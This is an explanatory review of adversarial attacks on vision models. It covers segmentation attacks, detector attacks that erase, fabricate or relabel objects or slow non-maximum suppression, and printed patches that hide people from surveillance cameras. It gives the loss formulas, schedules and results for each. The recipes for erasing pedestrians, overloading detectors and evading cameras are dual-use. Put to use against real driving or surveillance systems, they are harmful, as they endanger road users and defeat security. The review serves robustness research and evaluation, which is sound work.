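λ starts at zero, so the first step counts only the correctly classified pixels, and rises linearly to just below ½, where both groups count almost equally. Keeping λ at zero throughout, which is roughly what Dense Adversary Generation does, works less well because later steps can push a misclassified pixel back to its true class once the loss ignores it. Gu and colleagues found that small constant values of λ have a similar weakness, and that two curved schedules did about as well as the linear one.

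In the two-pixel example, the schedule favours the correctly classified pixel only early in the attack. The misclassified pixel contributes λ × 0.99 and the correctly classified one (1 − λ) × 0.1, and these are equal when λ is about 0.09. In a 100-step attack, the misclassified pixel has the larger influence again from step 20 onwards. Halfway through, it contributes 0.25 and the correctly classified pixel 0.075.

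Gu and colleagues also give an informal argument that they call a convergence analysis. They assume that pixels the model gets wrong on the clean image stay wrong after a small change, so a first step that ignores them should fool more pixels in total. Their measurements support this conclusion, since SegPGD left the networks they attacked with a lower mIoU than PGD did after the same number of steps.

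### CosPGD: a weight for each pixel

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace the two groups with a continuous weight. They treat the model's class probabilities at a pixel as a vector and compute its cosine similarity to a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. This comes to

wᵢ = p / √(sum of the squared probabilities of all classes)

where p is again the probability of the true class. The weight is near 1 for a confidently correct pixel and near 0 for a confidently wrong one. The attack then takes PGD steps on Σ wᵢLᵢ.

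For the misclassified pixel in the example, w is 0.01 / √(0.01² + 0.99²), or about 0.01. For the correctly classified pixel, it is 0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.99. With these weights held fixed, the two gradients become about 0.01 and 0.1, so the correctly classified pixel now has ten times the influence of the misclassified one.

Read literally, the published update also differentiates the weight instead of holding it fixed. The gradient at the misclassified pixel then changes sign and pulls the pixel towards its true class with a strength of about 0.04. In a two-class model, the pull stops at a true-class probability of roughly 0.4, so the pixel stays misclassified, but only by a small margin.

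Agnihotri and colleagues compared the attacks on Pascal VOC with a budget of 8/255. Both networks in the table have an mIoU of about 76 to 77% without an attack.

| Network | Attack | mIoU after 3 steps (%) | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | PGD | 10.69 | 7.02 | 6.79 | 7.01 |
| DeepLabV3 | SegPGD | 6.76 | 3.84 | 2.69 | 2.15 |
| DeepLabV3 | CosPGD | 4.44 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
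| PSPNet | PGD | 13.79 | 5.44 | 3.80 | 3.72 |
| PSPNet | SegPGD | 9.19 | 2.72 | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| PSPNet | CosPGD | 7.03 | 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

On DeepLabV3, PGD gets stuck at about 7% however long it runs. The sample images suggest that this is because PGD and SegPGD often make the model predict a single class for most of the image. That class occurs somewhere in the image, so the pixels there are still classified correctly. CosPGD keeps a high weight on those pixels and changes their predictions too.

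Agnihotri and colleagues' claim that CosPGD correctly identifies DeepLabV3 as the more robust network after only three steps, whereas SegPGD needs five, doesn't fit their own figures. After three steps of CosPGD, DeepLabV3 has the lower mIoU, 4.44% against 7.03%, and its mIoU is still lower after five. The order reverses only at ten steps, so by this measure SegPGD identifies the more robust network in fewer steps than CosPGD.

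For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss and the cosine against the chosen output, uses 1 − w as the weight, and subtracts the step, so pixels that already match the target count for little. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this form on optical flow, the task of estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames, with no motion anywhere as the target. On KITTI, a set of driving videos, the average distance from the target was almost the same after three steps (20.6 for CosPGD and 20.7 for PGD), but after 40 steps it was 4.8 for CosPGD and 7.3 for PGD. In untargeted attacks on optical flow, CosPGD did not clearly outperform PGD. The average error has no upper limit, so a huge error at a few pixels can raise it as much as a moderate error everywhere.

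CosPGD's lead over SegPGD also shrinks on models trained to resist attacks. On one such network, with a budget of 8/255, CosPGD reduced mIoU to 43.73% after 10 steps, compared with 44.46% for SegPGD. After 300 steps SegPGD was the stronger attack, reducing mIoU to 38.69%, compared with 39.52% for CosPGD. Agnihotri and colleagues reply that few people run white-box attacks for more than 100 steps. That is a fair defence of CosPGD as a fast attack, but anyone measuring a defended model's worst case has good reason to run more steps.

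### The Segmentation Ensemble Attack

Croce and colleagues concluded that no single loss is best for every model and budget. Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) therefore runs three attacks, each with its own loss, and keeps the most damaging results.

The first loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the true label. It measures how different two probability distributions are and, unlike cross-entropy, has an upper limit. Its gradient vanishes as the true class's probability approaches zero, so badly misclassified pixels gradually lose their influence on the attack. With two classes, the gradient is largest when the true class's probability is about 0.3, where the pixel is misclassified but could easily become correct again.

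The second is masked cross-entropy, which counts only the pixels that the model still classifies correctly. Its drawback, shared with SegPGD at λ = 0, is that pixels can flip back and forth between correct and incorrect.

The table shows how strongly each loss pulls on the two pixels of the example.

| Loss | Wrong pixel (p = 0.01) | Right pixel (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.10 |
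| SegPGD, first step | 0 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| SegPGD, end of a 100-step run | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| CosPGD, weights held fixed | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.10 |

The third loss targets mIoU. An attacker can't optimise mIoU one image at a time, because it is computed from pixel counts over the whole test set, so Croce and colleagues use an upper bound. Leaving false alarms (pixels wrongly given the class) out of the denominator of a class's IoU can only increase the result, which becomes the share of the class's pixels that the model gets right. The mIoU therefore can't exceed the average of these shares. To lower that average, the loss divides each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of pixels its class has in the training data. If roads cover a hundred times the area of pedestrians in the training data,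 one pedestrian pixel counts as much as a hundred road pixels.

Each attack runs for 300 steps with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Because the search sometimes got stuck, SEA uses twice the permitted budget for the first 90 steps, one and a half times the budget for the next 90, and the permitted budget for the last 120. Each time the budget shrinks, SEA clips the perturbation to fit and continues from there.

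SEA calculates the worst pixel accuracy by picking, for each image, the attack that left the fewest correct pixels. For mIoU, the best attack for one image depends on the attacks chosen for all the others. SEA therefore starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU overall, goes through the images in random order, and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the mIoU. The search usually settles after 5 to 10 rounds, though it may miss the best combination.

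The following results are for a robust network from the same paper, tested on Pascal VOC with a budget of 12/255. On clean images, the network has a pixel accuracy of 92.7% and an mIoU of 75.9%.

| Attack | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 56.6 | 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 45.3 | 15.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6 | 15.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5 | 10.3 |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 36.9 | 6.7 |
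| SEA | 28.1 | 5.5 |

SEA does better than any of its component attacks because different losses succeed on different images. It also uses 900 steps per image, three times as many as each of the other attacks. The individual losses beat SegPGD and CosPGD in the table with the same 300 steps, but they also used the shrinking budget, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the losses. SEA contains no black-box attack, and Croce and colleagues warn that it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that relies on gradient masking.

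### Finding the smallest perturbation

ALMA prox, a minimal-norm attack by Rony and colleagues, gives each pixel its own penalty weight, which it raises or lowers during the run depending on whether the pixel is still classified correctly. It can't search for a single weight c, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does, because a Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, each with its own condition to satisfy, and no single c suits them all.

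The L∞ norm causes a second difficulty. It depends only on the largest change in the image, so a gradient step on the norm would shrink one colour value and leave the others alone. Proximal splitting handles the two parts of the problem in turn. The attack first takes a gradient step on the pixel penalties. Then it replaces the resulting perturbation δ with the perturbation q that minimises

½‖q − δ‖₂² + s · ‖q‖∞

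where s is the step size. The solution clips every value of δ to a common limit β, and the attack finds β with a quick one-dimensional search. Suppose δ has only three values, 3, 2.5 and 0.5, and s is 1. The best limit is 2.25, so the step yields 2.25, 2.25 and 0.5. It lowers both of the large changes together and leaves the small one as it was. In practice the step also keeps each colour value within its valid range.

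The 99% success threshold also helps the optimisation. If the attack had to flip every pixel, the penalties on a few hard ones would keep growing and enlarge the perturbation for the whole image. ALMA prox therefore drops the hardest pixels, starting with none and reaching 1% by the last step. Rony and colleagues admit that the threshold is arbitrary, but argue that a segmentation with nearly every pixel wrong has failed for any practical purpose. On a Cityscapes image, however, 1% is about 21,000 pixels, so an attack can count as successful even if several distant pedestrians are still segmented correctly.

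A target segmentation that looks plausible is harder to reach. To build one for Cityscapes, Rony and colleagues took the most common class at each position in the training images and smoothed the result by hand. On DeepLabV3+, ALMA prox needed a median perturbation of 1.15/255 to produce it, almost five times as much as for an arbitrary wrong segmentation.

### Erasing pedestrians with one perturbation

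An attacker may want to change a single class and leave the rest of the scene intact. Metzen and colleagues did this in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), with one perturbation that removes pedestrians from the model's segmentations of many different street scenes. Such an attack needs a target segmentation without pedestrians for every image. One way to make it, described by Rony and colleagues, is to give each pixel of the unwanted class the label of the nearest pixel of another class. The attacker then looks for a single perturbation δ that brings the model's output close to these targets on average over a sample of images.

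The attack by Metzen and colleagues also used an early form of pixel weighting. According to Croce and colleagues, it stopped optimising pixels that the model already assigned to the target class with enough confidence. Gu and colleagues expect universal perturbations to be weaker than those computed for one image, since the same change has to work on every image.

This kind of attack barely changes the mIoU. If a model with 19 classes segments pedestrians with an IoU of 73% and the attack reduces that to zero without affecting the other classes, the mIoU falls by 73/19, or less than 4 points.

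### Transfer to other segmentation models

SegPGD and CosPGD need the model's gradients, but their perturbations also work on other models that are similar enough. Agnihotri and colleagues computed perturbations on DeepLabV3 and applied them to PSPNet, which used the same ResNet-50 backbone. After 20 steps, PSPNet's mIoU fell from 76.78% to 1.21% with CosPGD and to 4.58% with plain PGD.

Transfer between backbones is harder. *SegTrans* attributes this partly to context: a segmentation model can use a motorcycle to recognise its rider, so it may still recognise an object that the perturbation has disturbed. To weaken this dependence during optimisation, the SegTrans attack divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random patch in each and blacks out the rest. Each step sums the gradients from five such versions, so the perturbation has to work with many different fragments of the scene.

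In one test, the attacker computed perturbations on an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone and applied them to DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101. SegTrans lowered the mIoU on Pascal VOC by 62.6 points from a clean score of 75.62%. SegPGD lowered it by 41.3 points, CosPGD by 39.2 and EBAD, which combines several source models, by 49.9. The paper labels these drops in mIoU "attack success rate", although they are not shares of images. The size of the drop still depended on the source network's backbone. SegTrans lowered the mIoU of a PSPNet with ResNet-50 by 69.9 points when the source network shared that backbone, but by only 43.1 when the source used MobileNet.

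SegTrans also makes larger changes within the same 8/255 limit. Its images have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 30.6 decibels, against 37.7 for PGD, SegPGD and EBAD. This means a pixel typically changes by about 7.5 brightness steps under SegTrans and 3.3 under the others. MI-FGSM, an older attack designed for classifiers, also makes large changes, and it beat SegPGD and CosPGD in the same test with a drop of 51.1 points. Some of SegTrans's advantage may therefore come from its larger changes.

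The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, outlines whatever object a user marks with a click or a box, without naming its class. Agnihotri and colleagues transferred perturbations from DeepLabV3 to SAM and showed three sample images. SegPGD did not disrupt SAM's outlines, but with CosPGD, SAM missed a cow in one image and a road in another, and split a cyclist's thigh in the third. Agnihotri and colleagues give no scores, because SAM's outlines carry no class labels and are often finer than those in the datasets, which makes mIoU meaningless. The three images show that transfer to SAM is possible, but they are too few to show how often it happens.

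### What a robust mIoU means when the attack is weak

A model's mIoU under attack is an upper limit on its worst-case mIoU, since a better attack might lower the score. Gu and colleagues attacked a PSPNet that had been trained on Cityscapes using three-step PGD examples. Its mIoU was 28.79% after 10 steps of PGD, 9.29% after 40 and 3.95% after 100. A second PSPNet, trained using seven-step examples, scored 26.00% after 10 steps and 22.8% after 100. The first network therefore appears more robust in a 10-step test, although it is far weaker against 100 steps.

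*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2018) is a broad study of undefended networks that used the fast gradient sign method and iterative versions of it. Rony and colleagues consider its robustness figures greatly overestimated. It reported mIoUs of around 50% at a budget of 1/255, whereas ALMA prox left DeepLabV3+ with 2.1% at 0.55/255. The two results come from different networks, so the attacks may not account for the whole gap.

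Details of the code can matter as much as the choice of attack. Agnihotri and colleagues ran two versions of CosPGD on the same robust network, at 12/255 and for 300 steps. The remaining mIoU was 12.66% with softmax, which makes the class probabilities add up to one, and 21.09% with sigmoid, which converts each class's score separately. They also found an error in the released code for DDC-AT, a defence for segmentation models. The attack used to test it was written for colour values between 0 and 1, but the images ran from 0 to 255, so the published scores under white-box attack were wrong.

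## Attacks on object detectors that make objects vanish, appear, change class or slow the system

A detector under attack can miss an object, report one that isn't there, give an object the wrong class or take too long to run. An attacker can cause any of the first three errors using the detector's training loss, by changing the target of the loss and the sign of the gradient step. Slowing the system requires a different approach, which usually exploits non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that discards overlapping boxes.

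### Turning the training loss into an attack

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, keep the weights fixed and adjust the image. TOG is short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient". They explain the method on YOLOv3, a one-stage detector whose loss has four terms:

L = L_obj + a · L_noobj + b · L_box + L_class

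Here a and b are constants. Each candidate box i has an objectness score Cᵢ between 0 and 1, and one box is assigned to predict each true object.

- L_obj sums −log Cᵢ over the responsible boxes, so it falls as their objectness rises.
- L_noobj sums −log(1 − Cᵢ) over all other boxes, so it falls as their objectness drops.
- L_box is the squared error in the position and size of the responsible boxes.
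- L_class is the cross-entropy of the responsible boxes' class probabilities.

The attacker chooses a list of objects for the detector to report, computes the detector's loss against that list, and uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to change the image so that the loss falls. To make every object vanish, the attacker uses an empty list. No box is then responsible for an object, so L_obj, L_box and L_class are all zero and L_noobj covers every box. Reducing L_noobj lowers the objectness of all the boxes together, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) has no second-best box to keep.

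The table gives the recipes in the form used in a second paper by the same group, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020). "Objectness" there means L_obj and L_noobj together.

| Failure | List of objects | Terms used | Attacker's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error (untargeted) | The correct objects | All | Increase the loss |
| Objects vanish | Empty | Objectness | Reduce the loss |
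| False objects appear | Empty | Objectness | Increase the loss |
| Objects change class | Same boxes, new classes | All | Reduce the loss |

In the mislabelling attack, the box and objectness terms of the loss keep the boxes in place while the class term shifts their predicted labels towards the new ones. An attacker can also change the target for a single object. *TOG* shows a stop sign detected as an umbrella, and *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) describes hiding one chosen object by deleting its box and label from the target list.

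The objectness loss suits vanishing better than fabrication. The gradient of −log(1 − Cᵢ) with respect to the raw score behind Cᵢ is Cᵢ, so a box with an objectness of 0.9 has 90 times the influence of a box at 0.01. This helps an attacker who reduces the loss to make objects vanish, because the attack concentrates on the boxes that the detector would still report. When the attacker increases the loss to fabricate objects, the same boxes dominate even though they already count as detections. Plain cross-entropy causes the same problem in segmentation.

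The first paper used a different method for fabrication, increasing the whole loss measured against the detector's own output on the clean image. This also lowers the objectness of the real objects, so some could vanish while false ones appear. The second paper uses almost the same formula for its untargeted attack.

### Results on six detectors

Chow and colleagues used a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, and ten steps. They tested YOLOv3 with two backbones, SSD (another one-stage detector) at two input sizes, and the two-stage Faster R-CNN. Five of the six detectors were trained on Pascal VOC and one on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. The table shows the mAP in per cent. For mislabelling, the new class was either the second most likely or the least likely according to the detector's output.

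| Detector | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Second-choice class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD, 300 pixels | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD, 512 pixels | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
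| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

The two SSD models kept the most mAP under the vanishing attack, possibly because SSD outputs classes and boxes but no separate objectness score.

Chow and colleagues also computed universal perturbations that make objects vanish, using 12,800 training images and the same budget. These lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 with Darknet53 from 83.43% to 14.16%, but left the larger SSD at 46.17%. Computing the perturbation for YOLOv3 with MobileNet took eight hours, and applying it to an image took about a thousandth of a second. They trained each perturbation on the detector they then attacked, so the attacker needs that detector's gradients beforehand, though not during the attack. Chow and colleagues nevertheless call this a black-box attack.

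### How one-stage and two-stage detectors differ as targets

Several earlier attacks target the proposals of a two-stage detector. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) makes the detector misclassify a dense set of proposals, while RAP lowers the proposals' objectness scores and shifts their boxes. Neither applies directly to a one-stage detector, which has no proposals. TOG works on both designs because it needs only a differentiable training loss.

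Untargeted TOG reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 2.64% in 1.7 seconds per image, while DAG reduced it to 3.56% in 8 seconds and RAP to 4.78% in 4 seconds. TOG was faster partly because it made larger changes. It altered nearly every pixel, and its perturbation was roughly 30 times as large as DAG's in L2 norm, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger at equal perturbation size.

Attacks transferred unevenly between detectors. Perturbations computed on the 512-pixel SSD lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 67.37% to 35.98%, but those computed on Faster R-CNN lowered the SSD's mAP by less than 2 points. Both detectors use the VGG16 backbone, so the advantage that Xie and colleagues found for shared backbones does not always hold. Resizing the image explains little of the asymmetry. When Chow and colleagues shrank their Faster R-CNN examples from 600 to 500 pixels, Faster R-CNN still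 scored only 15.07%. Shrinking them to 300 pixels removed most of the effect, and the mAP recovered to 50.15%.

### Daedalus: boxes too small to overlap

YOLOv3 predicts three boxes per cell on grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells, or 10,647 boxes per image. Normally a confidence threshold and NMS discard nearly all of them. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) makes as many boxes as possible survive both steps.

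Its loss averages two terms over the boxes of the attacked classes:

(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

Reducing the first term raises each box's confidence towards 1, so the box passes the threshold. Reducing the second term shrinks the box until it no longer overlaps its neighbours. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels whose centres are 8 pixels apart have an intersection over union of 85%, and NMS would discard one. If the attack shrinks them to 6 × 6 pixels around the same centres, they no longer overlap and NMS keeps both. The attack minimises this loss together with the size of the perturbation, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does.

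Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the overlap of every pair of boxes directly. With 10,647 boxes, that can mean 56.7 million pairs at every step. This version took about 2,380 seconds per image, compared with 1,340 for the version that only shrinks boxes. The box-shrinking version also succeeded more often on ten test images, but the success rates are hard to compare because an attack counted as successful once it had cut its own loss by a set percentage.

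The attack reduced YOLOv3's mAP from between 45% and 59% to zero in all but its weakest settings. In the strongest settings, 99.9% of the reported boxes were false. Soft-NMS, a variant that lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of discarding them, did not help because the boxes didn't overlap. But the stronger settings needed much larger changes to the image. The average L2 distortion grew almost fivefold when Wang and colleagues required a 60% cut in the loss instead of 50%.

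A perturbation made for one detector transferred poorly to others, so Wang and colleagues optimised one image against YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet together, and it broke non-maximum suppression (NMS) in all three. They surveyed 1,696 detection projects on GitHub and found that 55% used one of these three models, often with the same published weights. An attacker who doesn't know which model a system uses may therefore already have a copy of it.

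### Slowing the detector down

Surviving boxes also slow NMS, because each round compares one box with all the others that remain. If 3,000 boxes of the same class all lie on one object, the first round takes 2,999 comparisons and discards all the other boxes. If none of them overlap, NMS must compare every pair. For n boxes that is n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so going from 300 boxes to 3,000 raises the number about a hundredfold, from 44,850 to 4,498,500.

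Daedalus creates this slow case but also ruins the output, which an operator would soon notice. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) sought the delay without the visible errors. They computed a universal perturbation that adds "phantom" objects to overload NMS while the detector continues to find the real ones. A loss function for this purpose has to raise the confidence of many empty boxes and limit their overlap, as in Daedalus, but also penalise the removal of original detections. The attacker can delay a video system by adding the same pattern to every frame.

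Later attacks include Overload, which was designed to attack edge devices, the small computers that process images close to the camera. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, also describes Groundswell, which places phantom objects where they interfere least with the real ones. On YOLOv5s, a small YOLO model, Groundswell increased the number of boxes entering NMS from 101 to about 19,000. If all the boxes were of one class and none overlapped, NMS would make about 180 million comparisons instead of 5,050. Another attack, Steal Now and Attack Later, assembles its images from components collected beforehand and needs no knowledge of the target model. It produced phantom objects in several detectors and in Google's Vision API, but this alone doesn't prove that it slowed them down.

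The delay depends on the hardware and the NMS implementation as much as on the attack. A processor that makes 100 million comparisons per second would take 45 milliseconds to process 3,000 non-overlapping boxes, which is longer than the 33 milliseconds YOLOv3 needed for a whole image in the tests by Chow and colleagues. A graphics chip that makes 10 billion comparisons per second would take less than half a millisecond. If the 3,000 boxes are spread evenly over 20 classes, an implementation that compares boxes only within a class needs only 223,500 comparisons. If an implementation passes at most 1,000 boxes to NMS, no attack can make it do more than 499,500 comparisons.

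A slowdown measured on one machine is therefore weak evidence about another. The survey describes a framework called EVADE that addresses this by testing Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a successor to Phantom Sponges on seven hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models. It also varies the models' export format and includes versions that use 8-bit arithmetic.

### Newer YOLO models and detection transformers

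Newer detectors are no safer than older ones when the attacker has access to their gradients. The attack in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) increases the whole training loss but changes only the pixels inside the boxes that the detector currently reports. It uses the gradient's actual size instead of its sign. The attack repeats until no boxes remain, the image reaches a chosen level of distortion, or the attack reaches a chosen success rate.

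On COCO, counting only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, the attack lowered the mAP of the largest YOLOv8 model from 40.02% to 0.05%. The mAP of a detector with a Swin Transformer backbone fell from 32.47% to 0.10%. The attack needed more iterations when objects overlapped. An image in which an orange overlapped a person took about 580 iterations, while an image without overlaps took 90.

Perturbations computed on large models transferred well to small ones. Those computed on the largest YOLOv8 lowered the smallest model's score from 25.04% to 1.42%, while those computed on the smallest left the largest at 29.52%. Pham and colleagues suggest that larger models yield more general perturbations. But their attack also changes the image more when it targets a larger model. On a sample image, the distortion (one minus the correlation between the original and altered images) was 0.0004 for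 the smallest model and 0.056 for the largest. Because the tests didn't use the same distortion limit for every model, it's unclear whether the perturbations transferred better because they were more general or because they were larger. The paper's claim that its attack transfers better than DAG is also weak, because the two sets of results come from different detectors and datasets.

DETR, the first detection transformer, returns one prediction for each of a fixed set of learned queries, so it has no dense grid of objectness scores and no NMS. Daedalus and the latency attacks on NMS therefore do not apply to it. Perturbations computed on other models also lose much of their effect when transferred to DETR. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, cite results in which transferred DAG examples lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1% to 28.6%, at twice the perturbation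 budget that they use themselves.

A direct attack works much better. DETR's encoder divides the image into small regions and computes how much attention each one should give every other region. Jayasundara and colleagues take the regions inside the detected objects and choose a corrupted pattern for their raw attention scores. PGD then alters the image until the real scores come close to that pattern, using a loss that contains no boxes, classes or objectness scores. The simplest pattern sets every score to zero, so each region of an object draws equally on the whole image and loses its own context.

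With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, this reduced DETR's mAP to 0.97%, while random noise of the same size left it at 39.9%. AFOG, a 2025 attack on the detection loss, had reduced it to 4.1% with the same budget and number of steps. Three other corrupted patterns brought DETR below 3%. On DINO, a newer detection transformer in which each region attends to only a few others, the best pattern reduced the mAP from 56.8% to 1.44%. The lead over AFOG was smaller on a version of DINO with over a billion parameters, where the new attack with the all-zero pattern left 11.56% and AFOG left 12.2%.

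### What a single mAP figure hides

Suppose an image set contains ten cars and a detector finds them all. If an attack makes every car vanish, the average precision for cars is zero. If it adds 990 false cars with higher confidence than the real ones, precision never exceeds 10/1,000, so the average precision is at most 1%. The two scores are almost the same, but the first attack would make a driving system fail to brake, while the second would make it brake unnecessarily. If the 990 false cars have lower confidence than the real ones, the average precision stays at 100%, even though the system may react to all of them.

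Chow and colleagues therefore define a separate success rate for each failure. For vanishing, it is the share of previously detected objects that no longer have a box. For mislabelling, it is the share that keep their box but are given the attacker's chosen class. For fabrication, it is the share of images with more detections than before, so a single extra box is enough for an image to count as a success. They also count the reported objects, and this number falls sharply under vanishing, rises sharply under fabrication and hardly changes under mislabelling.

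These measures can rank attacks differently from the mAP. Attacks that aimed for the least likely class left a lower mAP on all six detectors than those that aimed for the detector's second choice. With the least likely class as the target, nearly all the objects got a wrong label, but fewer than 80% got the target label. An attacker who needs one particular label would do better to aim for the second choice.

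Separate tests also show which failure is easiest to cause on a given task. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) ran the three TOG attacks on an undefended SSD trained to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the KITTI driving data. With a small L2 budget, fabrication lowered its mAP from 79.8% to 21.1%, vanishing lowered it to 32.7%, and mislabelling lowered it to 34.8%. These figures don't measure delay, which requires timing each image on the machine that will run the detector and counting the boxes that enter NMS.

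## Printed patches and objects that fool detectors in front of a camera

The attacks on detectors described so far change an image after the camera has captured it, so the attacker needs access to the image data. An attacker without that access can still change the scene, for instance by holding up a printed pattern or sticking one on a road sign. The pattern has to still work after being printed, and at distances, angles and light levels that the attacker can't control. Physical attacks mostly use adversarial patches because a camera could miss a fainter pattern.

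### A patch that hides people from a camera

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a patch about 40 cm wide that hides the person holding it from YOLOv2, a one-stage detector. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had concentrated on stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, size and pose, so Thys and colleagues optimised a single patch over many photographs of different people. They pasted the current patch onto the middle of each person the detector had found, ran the detector again, and adjusted the patch's pixels to reduce

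L = L_obj + α · L_print + β · L_smooth

where α and β are constants that set the weight of the last two terms.

- L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. Reducing the maximum also deals with overlapping boxes, because as soon as one box drops below another, the other becomes the maximum.
- L_print measures, for every pixel of the patch, how far its colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce, and adds up these distances.
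- L_smooth adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. A distant camera blends neighbouring points of the patch into one pixel, so a very fine pattern would blur into a uniform colour.

Before pasting the patch, they rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, changed its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise, all at random. They also tried replacing L_obj with a loss that used either the detector's class score for "person" or the product of objectness and class score. The table shows the recall on test images from INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs.

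| Patch | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Minimises the class score | 77.58 |
| Minimises objectness × class score | 39.31 |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46 |

Thys and colleagues counted only the people YOLOv2 detected without a patch, so recall starts at 100%. The best patch hid about 74% of these people, while a patch of random noise hid about 13%.

Minimising the class score did little better than noise. The class probabilities for a box add up to one, so the probability of "person" can fall only if that of another class rises. Thys and colleagues found that this approach tended to make the detector label the person as another class, and one of the patches that minimised the product of the class and objectness scores resembled a teddy bear. They expected such a patch to transfer poorly to detectors trained without teddy bears. Objectness is a separate score,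 so the attack can lower it without raising another, which probably explains why minimising it worked better.

The recall figures come from patches pasted digitally into photographs. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch and report that it worked quite well, but give no success rate. The patch had to be near the middle of the body, where it had always been during optimisation, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. According to the 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, researchers have since printed such patches on T-shirts.

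### Expectation over transformation

The random rotations and brightness changes are a simple case of expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed for image classifiers. An ordinary adversarial example is optimised for one exact grid of pixels and often stops working when the camera moves slightly. EOT instead looks for an example that works on average over many views:

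maximise E[log P(t | r(x′)) − λ · d(r(x′), r(x))]

Here r is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of distance or light, and E is the average over the transformations the attacker allows for. P(t | r(x′)) is the model's probability for the target class t after the transformation, d is the visible difference between the altered and original versions, and λ is the weight given to that difference.

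Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the attack estimates it from samples:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current adversarial example and run the model on the results.
3. Average the losses and carry the gradient back through the model and the transformations to the example.
4. Take a small step, clip the colours to their valid range and start again with new transformations.

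For a solid object, the transformation is a computer rendering from a random viewpoint, and the attack changes the colours on the object's surface. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with such a surface and photographed it from 100 different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. Making an attack robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger and more visible perturbation.

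### The dispute over road signs

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that detectors in moving vehicles are harder to fool, because a perturbation might work from one distance but a car sees a sign from many distances and can take a majority vote over the frames. They photographed printed stop signs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered with an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, the attack made almost no difference, and YOLO found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones. When they drove a car towards printed signs fixed to a real stop sign, the detector rarely misread the altered signs. In the one case they describe, it reported a sports ball in two frames.

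The photographs are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, which left the attack little room to show an effect. Perturbations that Lu and colleagues computed on a sign classifier with the fast gradient sign method even worked better from further away, cutting the recognition rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. None of the attacks optimised a sign for more than one view, so the tests couldn't show what EOT might achieve.

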